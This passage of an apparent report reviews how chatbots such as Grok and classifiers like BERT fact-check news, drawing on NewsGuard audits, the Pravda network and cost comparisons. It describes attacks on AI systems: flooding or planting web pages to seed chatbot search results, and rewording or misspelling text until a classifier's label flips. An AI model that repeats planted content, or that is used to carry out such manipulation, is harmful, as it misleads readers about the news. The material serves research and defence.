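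Most questions to Grok about posts on X arrive before any correction. Wack and Warren found that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply in January and February 2026. Community Notes take longer, because X shows a note only if its ratings are good enough. Of the 29,294 posts that people asked Grok about, 968 displayed a note when Wack and Warren collected their data, and only 55 of those had one before the first question. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts they studied, about 11%, had attracted any Community Notes activity.

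Grok gave a plain "true" or "false" on 78% of the posts it answered questions about, and declined to judge only 2%. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Without a named source or link, a reader can't tell from the answer whether Grok found a report on the event or guessed from the post's wording.

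Renault and colleagues found that the two bots gave matching ratings on 52.6% of the posts that both had judged, while on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The bot on X may use a cheaper or faster setting. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

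### Wars in progress

Demand for fact-checking is greatest during war, when evidence is thinnest. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half were about verifying something.

An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, reached more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute. Grok placed the airport variously in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza and Tehran, and cited text that was not in the picture. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed the damage in Tel Aviv. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. New York time,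 and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times to reject the video, although some later answers still called the footage real.

Another fake video showed buildings in Tel Aviv collapsing after an Iranian strike. Grok called it real in several answers and cited accurate reports of real strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, but none of them was about the video. In a war, there will be true reports of something similar to almost any invented scene. DeepSeek-v3 made the same mistake when it took evidence that Foxx and Holmes were in a relationship as evidence that they had married.

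Grok's answers varied less on a written rumour. On 13 June a post seen by more than four million people claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In over 170 answers, Grok consistently said it could not verify this, which was sensible in the first days of a war. A thorough search might have done better, because the same account had posted the story earlier as an April Fool's joke.

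These results come from a 2025 version of Grok and from examples that DFRLab chose because they had spread widely, so they are a poor guide to how often the bot errs. But chatbots made the same kind of error about the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Several of the fakes that misled the chatbots Full Fact tested came from that war, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the volume and reach of its manipulated content as far greater than in earlier conflicts.

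A chatbot can also label true news as false. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that in July 2025 Grok misidentified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. An Associated Press photographer had taken it at a community kitchen in Gaza on 26 July 2025. Users repeated Grok's answer and called for X to flag the genuine picture as misinformation.

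Grok's improvement on the airport video depended on a note that volunteers had written. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer notes, but they don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the drop. If people ask Grok instead of writing notes, Grok will have fewer notes to cite.

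Other AI systems now write some of the missing notes, and they don't have to answer every question. In their field test of notes written by an LLM, Li and Bakker had the model find the post on X, identify its author and read the top replies for signs of a joke or parody before it searched for evidence. They instructed it to return nothing if it couldn't find enough evidence to check the post. A user who tags Grok expects a reply within a minute, but nobody notices a missing note, so a system like Li and Bakker's can wait until the evidence exists.

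## When the search results themselves are false

Waiting for evidence helps only if that evidence is true. On 14 June 2025, early in the war between Israel and Iran, anonymous accounts on X posted a screenshot from Flightradar24, a website that tracks aircraft. It showed a Cargolux plane over Iran. Cargolux is a Luxembourg freight airline in which a Chinese state airline holds a minority stake. The accounts claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder, the device that broadcasts its position, and secretly flown to Iran. The same day, Jackson Hinkle, a pro-Iran commentator in Florida, announced that China had sent Iran a jet carrying military aid. His post drew 688,300 views.

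No Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. In *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*, an article for the ratings company NewsGuard, Lin traces the mistake to the icon on the map. Flightradar24 no longer had data for the plane, so it temporarily showed an estimated route. The site's flight history showed that none of the Cargolux flights in the screenshots had landed in Iran, and the airline denied the story on its website.

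By then established outlets had picked up the claim. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported it on 17 June, and others, including the Australian site News.com.au, repeated it, citing the Telegraph. Anyone who searched for the flight after that would have found several well-known publications reporting the claim and little more than a freight company's denial to contradict it. Searches for new and obscure claims often return results like these, because the people spreading a claim write about it before anyone has a reason to refute it. A model that follows the majority of the pages it finds will repeat the claim.

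On 20 June NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had flown military aid to Iran. Six repeated the claim as fact, including Google's Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Perplexity's bot on X had already told a user that "multiple credible reports confirm that a Chinese cargo plane recently landed in Iran." The reports all relied on the same misread screenshots, and a system that counts pages treats each copy as separate confirmation.

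The Musk headline was easier because no reputable outlet had reported it. For the cargo flight, preferring established outlets to anonymous accounts would have led a chatbot towards the wrong answer. NewsGuard gave the Telegraph a reliability score of 75 out of 100 and News.com.au a score of 100.

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, argue that a chatbot can't contact the airline or the tracking company, as a reporter would have done here. NewsGuard did email Flightradar24, but it had also looked up the flight numbers in the site's history, which a model that can open web pages might have been able to do. The model would first have had to notice that all the coverage rested on one kind of evidence, and then check that evidence.

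### NewsGuard's audits

The cargo flight was one of ten false claims in NewsGuard's audit for June 2025. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and give each chatbot three prompts about each one, 30 in total. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim. A "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. A "malign" prompt imitates a propagandist who wants the chatbot to produce something false, and sometimes includes instructions for bypassing its safeguards.

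The analysts sort the replies by whether they debunk the claim, give no verdict, or repeat it. A reply that repeats the claim with a word of caution still counts as repeating it.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share giving no verdict fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard blames web search. Chatbots used to decline some questions because of their training cutoff or because the subject was sensitive, but now they answer from whatever a search finds, including pages that propagandists have planted.

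The comparison looks different beside the results NewsGuard has published for other months. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives counts for the first round, in July 2024, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives rates for July 2025.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no verdict | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
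| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate at which chatbots repeated falsehoods fell by a third from one July to the next but almost doubled from one August to the next. The claims change every month, and each one accounts for a tenth of the prompts, so one or two unusually persuasive rumours can shift the rate by several points. The only steady trend in the table is that replies without a verdict disappeared.

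Chatbots also debunked more claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, 65% against 51%. NewsGuard (2025) reported in a press release that its broader failure rate, which counts missing verdicts as well as false ones, fell from 49% to 35%. Part of the increase in false replies came from answering more often. In August 2024 the chatbots reached a verdict on 69% of prompts and repeated the falsehood on 18%, so about 26% of their verdicts were wrong. If they had answered every prompt with the same error rate, they would have repeated 26% of the claims. The remaining rise, from 26% to 35%, could reflect worse judgement, harder claims, or the difficulty of the questions they used to avoid.

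Web search may have contributed, but these audits can't isolate its effect. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, or from two bad replies to five out of 30 prompts, but Gemini could already search the web in 2024. Claude gained search between the two audits, yet its rate didn't change. The worst performers in 2025 were Inflection's Pi, at 57%, and Perplexity, which is built around search, at 47%.

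NewsGuard has run newer general audits but now publishes less about them. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at more than 28% across 11 chatbots. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026, but the public summary, dated 8 June, gives no rate.

### How far to trust the percentages

NewsGuard's audits test chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, and a developer could improve a poor score by making a chatbot suspicious of all news. The audits would never record an error like Grok's mistake over the genuine photograph from Gaza.

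The malign prompts are a fair test of safeguards, but they don't measure fact-checking. If a user asks for an article arguing that China armed Iran and the chatbot writes one, NewsGuard records a false claim, even though the chatbot might have called that claim false if asked directly. The 35% figure includes these results.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends both the leading and the malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because real users include people with agendas. That is a good defence of the leading prompts, since someone who has just seen a rumour often asks why the event happened, not whether it did, and a useful checker should correct the premise. The NewsGuard figures that exclude the malign prompts are the fairest measure of how well chatbots judge whether news is true.

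NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in how often chatbots spread false claims. It sells data to AI companies for training and safeguards, and in June 2026 it launched a rival chatbot, NewsGuard AI, for $6 a month. NewsGuard (2026) advertised the chatbot by stating that leading models spread false claims 35% of the time, but that figure was from August 2025, and the January 2026 rate of just over 28% was already public.

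NewsGuard AI's design shows how hard it is to keep false claims out of search results. The product draws only on 12,000 publishers that the company rates as reliable. Such a filter would have excluded the anonymous accounts in the cargo-flight story, but based on the June 2025 scores it would presumably have let in News.com.au, which repeated the claim. The company also uses a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims that its journalists have debunked. The catalogue would stop the cargo story only after somebody had entered it, so it would not help in the first days.

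Outsiders can't easily repeat an audit. NewsGuard warns that anyone who tries weeks later will probably get different replies, since debunks will have appeared by then, and Full Fact's before-and-after test supports this. So nobody can confirm a published rate afterwards, although NewsGuard offers researchers fresh claims and prompts on request.

### Claims about China and Taiwan

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (July 2026), Lin and Blachez asked 11 chatbots about ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. Five targeted Western countries and five targeted Taiwan. The audit's main figures exclude the malign prompts. The table gives the share of replies containing false information.

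| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| All ten claims | 24% | 33% |

The two Mandarin rows average about 32%, so one of the published figures is slightly off. The subject of a question mattered more than its language, which made a difference of roughly nine points. English questions about Taiwan were more likely to get a false reply than Mandarin questions about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international outlets carry little local news from Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source on it.

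One of the claims was that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Vibe, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, found no credible evidence for this when asked neutrally in English. When asked the same question in Mandarin, it replied that "multiple media reports" confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that French investigators have linked to employees of Chinese state media. Mistral told NewsGuard that Vibe relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones.

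The citations show that search supplied some of the falsehoods. Others may have come from the models' memory, but the audit had no run with search switched off to test this. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* which found that nearly a quarter of the material on Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training collection closely matched the wording of state-coordinated media. Three chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi, did worse in English than in Mandarin, which the language explanation doesn't predict. ChatGPT had the lowest rate overall, 13%. The audit also included Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old by July 2026.

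A month later, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed on pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Any reply that didn't debunk the claim counted as a failure, and the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Their high failure rate therefore reflects censorship more than poor search results. The Western 24% and July's 24% for English measure different things and match only by coincidence.

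Audits of a single chatbot are based on very few replies. Blachez (2026) found that Mistral's Le Chat repeated false claims about the Iran war 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. If each language had the usual 30 prompts, those rates represent 15 and 17 replies.

### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot that repeats a rumour has to be compared with what most people would otherwise use, a search engine. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published the results of putting 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises the test in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, an article that began as an AI draft. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote the questions, and based each question on a false narrative that China, Iran or Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026.

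| What NPR examined | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |

The chatbots debunked the narrative in about three-quarters of their replies, and in nearly a fifth they neither debunked it nor failed outright. The search engines failed about twice as often as the chatbots, even though the standard for them was lenient. A search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information, so a page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass and leave the reader to pick the right one.

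One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery about a thousand years old. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. All the chatbots rejected the premise.

The AI summaries that search engines place above their links also debunked most of the narratives, but they did worse than the links. NPR collected 62 of these summaries. Google's appeared for all but three of the questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that many of the replies counted as failures still gave useful context and links, and that few people would type such questions.

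The 7% is far below the 24% to 35% in NewsGuard's own audits, and several differences could explain the gap. The questions concerned state propaganda, which fact-checkers watch closely. Some of the narratives were up to eight months old, so published debunks probably existed for many of them. NPR counted a failure when a chatbot didn't challenge the narrative, while NewsGuard also counts replies that repeat a claim with a caution. NewsGuard's involvement is no reason to discount the result, because it sells a competing product and gains little from a finding that ordinary chatbots do well.

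Even a chatbot that resists a false narrative can misidentify where the narrative came from. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

### The Pravda network

In the cargo-flight case, the search results were wrong mostly by accident. The Pravda network appears to be a deliberate attempt to corrupt them. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* describes it as 150 web domains run from Moscow. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard found only 207 false claims behind them, an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim, and concluded that the network aimed to influence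 chatbots rather than win readers.

Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. The articles could enter the text used to train new models, or they could fill the search results that a chatbot reads when it answers. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's claims in March 2025, they repeated the claims in 33.5% of replies, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots failed 24% of the time in May 2025, counting missing verdicts as failures. Counted in roughly the same way, the March figure would be 52%.

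Alyukov and colleagues challenged this account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for relying on obscure ones, and for counting replies that flagged a claim as disinformation alongside replies that endorsed it.

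On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked falsehoods to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known falsehoods, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 replies.

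Only 21 replies, or 5%, supported the falsehood. A Pravda site appeared as a source in 34 replies, nearly all from Copilot. Four of those used the link to support the claim. Most of the others cautioned that the claim was unverified or associated the site with disinformation, but about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

All but a few of the Pravda links appeared in answers to the most specific questions, 14 to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the team's own narrow ones. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced such links across every type of question. Because the links were concentrated in the specific ones, they conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when nothing better is available.

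The data fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out deliberate flooding. Somebody who publishes millions of articles would expect them to have the most effect where they have no competition, and so would have good reason to choose claims that no newspaper has covered. The network itself created the gap in reliable coverage on the question about Armenian laboratories, because the story existed only on its sites. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, treats flooding and data voids as two problems that can make each other worse, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids.

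The two sides disagree mainly about how often this matters. Alyukov and colleagues think that few people ask such narrow questions, so few will ever see a Pravda link. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) supports them. It counts about 130 disinformation sources in four chat assistants' answers about Russia and Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. That is under half a percent of the roughly 28,700 sources the assistants cited in the whole study. On the other side, people who have just read a strange claim on social media are the ones who will ask a narrow question about it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* also found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, where a chatbot could pick up a claim without visiting the original site.

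*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that flooding isn't necessary. The researchers found or created 56 topics with little reliable coverage, published a single web page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. In 31% of the replies, the chatbot linked to the planted page, and it nearly always used the page's content too. Only 26.8% of the replies that used the content included any warning about it. Sceptical questions made the chatbots only slightly less likely to use the page, and there was no large difference between chatbots.

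Guerra and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the planted page's content appeared, whether or not the chatbot endorsed it, so their 31% success rate doesn't measure how often chatbots gave false verdicts. Their questions also contained the terms used on the planted pages, on the assumption that something, such as a post in a parents' forum, had already led the user to those terms. Breaking news creates the same conditions without any planning. After the shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false stories blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information, and searches for the town's name brought them up.

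If missing coverage is the main problem, a published fact-check should make a large difference. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack and others of false narratives that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. The 17-point gap may overstate the effect of a fact-check, because the narratives chosen by fact-checkers may be easier to recognise as false. Models rejected most of the narratives even without a certified fact-check, so they don't always repeat whatever they find when credible coverage is sparse.

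### How a false story gets past a classifier

A fine-tuned classifier doesn't read search results, so nobody can mislead it by publishing web pages. Pravda's 3.6 million articles could affect it only if its developers retrained it on them with the wrong labels. But it judges a story only by its text, which the author of a false story controls.

Hinkle's post about the cargo plane was in capital letters and named no source. A classifier trained on ISOT, the corpus of Reuters reports and articles from flagged sites, would probably have called the post fake. The Telegraph made the same claim in ordinary newspaper prose, and the same classifier might well have called its report real. The plane hadn't flown to Iran, so both were false, but the classifier's answer would have depended on who wrote up the claim.

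Language models have made that kind of rewriting easy. A propagandist no longer needs to know how a news agency attributes a statement or where it puts the weekday. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, an LLM's rewording lowered BERT's accuracy by about 61 points. A real attacker would do less harm, because Wan and colleagues had arranged BERT's training data so that it learned a misleading cue, whereas a propagandist has to work with whatever cues a classifier already uses.

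Rewriting with an LLM can also backfire, because some classifiers are biased against machine-written text. But an attacker who can query a classifier can keep changing the wording until the label switches. Misspelling one word was enough to switch it for Raza and colleagues' headline about a flu treatment. A frozen classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, so a version that gets through once will get through everywhere that classifier is used until its developers retrain it. A planted web page usually works for less time, because a single good fact-check can displace it from the search results.

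Imitating a trusted outlet also fools chatbots, but the imitation has to be of the source. NewsGuard found in August 2025 that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian sites made to look like them. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on American elections in September 2026, and 48.2% of 168 replies cited at least one partisan site posing as a local newspaper. Only one reply identified such a site as partisan. These sites have political backers and don't necessarily publish falsehoods, but a chatbot that can't tell them from a real local paper is unlikely to notice when one publishes something false.

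## Cost, repeatability and combined systems

Both kinds of system can be fooled, so a newsroom or social network choosing between them will also consider what each verdict costs and whether the same question would get the same answer tomorrow. The classifier is much cheaper and more consistent, which is the main reason researchers still try to combine it with an LLM instead of replacing it.

### One million posts a day

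Suppose a classifier the size of BERT has to check a million posts a day, each 100 tokens long. It uses each of its 110 million weights roughly once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a post takes about 22 billion operations. A graphics card running at a trillion operations a second, a small fraction of what data-centre cards can do, would need about 0.02 seconds per post and six hours for the day's posts. If the machine cost $10,000, lasted three years and used 500 watts around the clock at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about $12 a day. Even if the real cost were several times higher, the comparison with chatbots would not change.

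The developer of a search-enabled model's application pays per search and per token. In August 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the model's usual rate for the text the search returned. Chat-latest, the model it listed for ChatGPT, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The amount of text varies between searches, but OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 tokens per search for two of its older small models (*Flagship models*), and the example uses that number.

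| Item | Per post | Price | One million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search fee | 1 search | $10 per 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Reading the results | 8,000 tokens | $5 per million | $40,000 |
| Instructions and the post itself | 200 tokens | $5 per million | $1,000 |
| Verdict with brief reasons | 200 tokens | $30 per million | $6,000 |
| Total | | | $57,000 |

That is nearly $21 million a year, several thousand times the cost of the classifier. Most of the money pays for the text the model reads. A second search for each post would add about $50,000 a day, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add $30,000. A model with token prices ten times lower would cut the daily total to $14,700, but no model could bring it below $10,000, because the search fee is the same for all of them. A small model can still save a lot on the rest. In LiveFact, where the researchers supplied the evidence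 and paid for no searches, Xu and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model cost a fourteenth as much as comparable GPT models. A company that owns both the model and the search index pays only its own running costs, so X's costs for Grok are probably quite different.

The chatbot is also slower. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer users on X in early 2026. If a million checks a day each took that long, about 680 would be in progress at any moment. A minute is fine for a reader asking about one post, but too slow for a network to label posts before anyone sees them.

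These figures exclude staff costs. The classifier needs labelled news, and more of it if its developers retrain it. Eight people spent four weeks reviewing 10,000 articles for Raza and colleagues, which would cost far more than a year of the classifier's electricity. A search-enabled model needs no labels, so it may well be cheaper for a newsroom that checks a few hundred claims a day. At the prices above, 300 checks would cost about $17.

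### Getting the same answer twice

A frozen classifier always gives the same text the same label, so if somebody disputes a verdict a year later, its developer can rerun the classifier and get the same result.

A chatbot normally chooses its words with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question at the same moment can get different answers, as users did when they asked Grok about the fake airport video. The company may also change the model behind the name. When Full Fact tested chatbots on real rumours, it used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs without specifying an exact model, and it couldn't tell which versions the public was using in the apps. Even a fixed model with the randomness turned off would answer differently once the search results changed. Developers can reduce the variation by requesting a dated version of the model and saving every page it reads. Outsiders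 can also inspect the saved pages to see what the verdict was based on. A classifier gives the same verdict each time it checks the same text, but it doesn't provide reasons to inspect.

Full Fact has since begun to measure this variation. For ten weeks in 2026 it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, and its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the findings. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on consistency, factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

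The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model completely abandoned the coherent answer it had been giving. A recurring problem was that chatbots sometimes gave an old figure as the current one or missed a policy change, which matters when somebody is asking what they are entitled to. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations.

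These questions are easier to answer consistently than questions about breaking news, because official pages on voter ID exist and seldom change. So the results probably understate how much chatbots' answers vary about a two-hour-old rumour.

Consistency and timeliness can conflict. A chatbot that gives the same answer about a law before and after it changes is consistent but wrong the second time. When Grok corrected itself on the airport video after a Community Note appeared, it became less consistent but more accurate. A classifier is the extreme case, since its verdict on a given text stays the same whatever happens later. But it isn't fully consistent by the standard in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, which requires an answer to stay materially the same over time and "when asked in different ways". A single misspelling can flip a classifier's verdict, as it did in Raza's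 study.

### A cheap filter in front of an expensive checker

Because the classifier is cheaper, it can judge every post and pass only the doubtful ones to the search-enabled model. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.95, and the classifier's verdict stands if it gives one label at least that probability. Otherwise the search-enabled model looks for evidence, and if it abstains, the post goes to a person. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the Musk headline a probability of 0.82 for "fake", so the post would go to the search-enabled model, which would settle it with a search.

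Suppose the classifier is confident about 90% of posts and right about 97% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest. Alone, it would be 93.3% accurate. If a search-enabled model judged only the posts the classifier was unsure about and got 90% of them right, the combined system would be 96.3% accurate. It would cost about $5,700 a day, a tenth of the cost of using the search-enabled model on every post.

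Of the 37,000 errors left each day, the classifier would make 27,000 with high confidence, so those articles would never reach the search. The arrangement depends on the classifier having low confidence when it is wrong, which is least likely with fresh news because it learns its confidence from old articles. Anyone who had set a confidence threshold for Verma's DistilBERT on its tuning articles, where its score was almost perfect, would have trusted it too much. A classifier could easily label a false report in ordinary newspaper prose, like the Telegraph's story about the Cargolux flight, "real" with high confidence.

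The last handover has a similar weakness, because it also depends on how well the LLM's confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Yang and colleagues measured the gap between the two on Chinese news in *CANDY* (2025). On simple prompts without search, the average gap was about 7 points for GPT-4o and 27 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.2. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for most of the smaller models.

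It would be safer to use the cheap classifier to choose which posts need a search than to judge whether they are true. It could set aside posts that make no factual claim, and group posts that make the same claim so that one search covers them all. A platform could then use its searches on the claims that are spreading fastest. The classifier might still discard a post that needed checking, but its errors would not cause anyone to see a wrong label.

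### An LLM as adviser to a small model

Another kind of combined system uses the LLM's analysis as input to the classifier, which makes the final classification. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*. They first tested GPT-3.5 alone and found that it performed worse than a fine-tuned BERT with every prompt, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, although its analyses were often sensible. Lu and Setiawan summarize the finding by describing LLMs as weak judges on their own but useful advisers.

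Hu's team then built a system called ARG to use those analyses. GPT-3.5 writes one analysis of a news item's wording and another of whether the story fits common sense, each ending in a verdict. Small BERT-type encoders turn the item and the two analyses into vectors, and an attention mechanism adjusts the vectors for the item and each analysis based on the other. During training, the system also predicts whether GPT-3.5's verdicts are right, and from this it learns to weight each analysis by how useful it is. A final layer combines everything into a label.

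A cheaper version, ARG-D, needs no LLM once trained. It learns to imitate ARG's internal representation from the news item alone. The table gives approximate macro-F1 scores on a collection of Chinese Weibo posts and on GossipCop, with test items dated later than the training items.

| System | Weibo posts | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.77 |
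| ARG-D | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ARG | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The LLM's advice raised the small model's score by two or three points, about the same as the gap between BERT and GPT-3.5 on the Chinese posts. ARG-D kept roughly half of that gain at BERT's running cost. Hu's team also tried a cascade in which ARG-D handled the items it classified with high confidence and passed the rest to ARG. This recovered some of the remaining accuracy with far fewer calls to the LLM.

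ARG still needs plenty of labelled examples. With only a few, it finished well behind ZoFia in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. The finding that BERT judges better than an LLM was based on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so it may not hold for a 2026 model. The finding that a small model can learn when to trust a larger one doesn't depend on BERT being the better judge.

Other papers use LLM explanations in related ways. In *FakeGPT*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2023) identified nine features of fake news from ChatGPT's explanations and wrote a prompt naming such features, which improved the chatbot's verdicts. *FactGuard* (2025) uses an LLM to reduce a story to the events it reports, so that writing style counts for less. It also has a distilled version that needs no LLM. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) uses explanations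 to detect false stories reworded to stir emotion, which mislead ordinary classifiers. FactAgent does not use a trained judge, and Li and colleagues present its independence from labelled data as an advantage.

In ARG, GPT-3.5 advises the small model without searching the web. It comments on how a story reads and whether it sounds plausible, and both comments would have favoured the Cargolux story once a newspaper had written it up. Giving the small model a summary of search results instead would fix this, but would also bring back the search fee and the dependence on whatever the search finds.

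### What AI verdicts do to readers

Most people who ask a chatbot about a news item make up their own minds afterwards, so a verdict is useful only if it improves their judgement. Two experiments found apparently opposite results on whether it does.

CANDY is a collection of 20,435 true and false claims from Chinese rumour-checking sites. LLMs without search did worse on claims from after their training cutoff. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 86.2% on claims from before its cutoff, which the study takes as November 2023, and 76.2% on later ones. The study also had 48 people, with education from elementary school to a master's degree, judge 140 of the claims. Some worked alone and others could use the search engine Baidu, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o with web search. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over the four education levels.

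| Help available | Claims before November 2023 | Claims after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Baidu | 78.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 84.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o's own verdicts, no person | 78 | 71 |

People who had both GPT-4o and Baidu did best at every level of education. They beat GPT-4o's own verdicts by 7 to 11 points, so they were overruling some of its mistakes. The paper reports that GPT-4o helped every group more than Baidu did, but its figures include two exceptions, undergraduates on the newer claims and master's students on the older ones. On the newer claims, the average difference between the two tools was under one point. GPT-4o's advantage over Baidu came mainly from claims that may have been covered in its training data.

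Each published score is an average of only three people, because the 12 people at each education level were spread over four conditions. The fact-checking sites had already published a verdict on every claim, and a search could have found it, so the experiment provides little evidence about news that nobody has checked.

In the other experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). Some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5, could click to see one, or saw a fact-check written by people. The team measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

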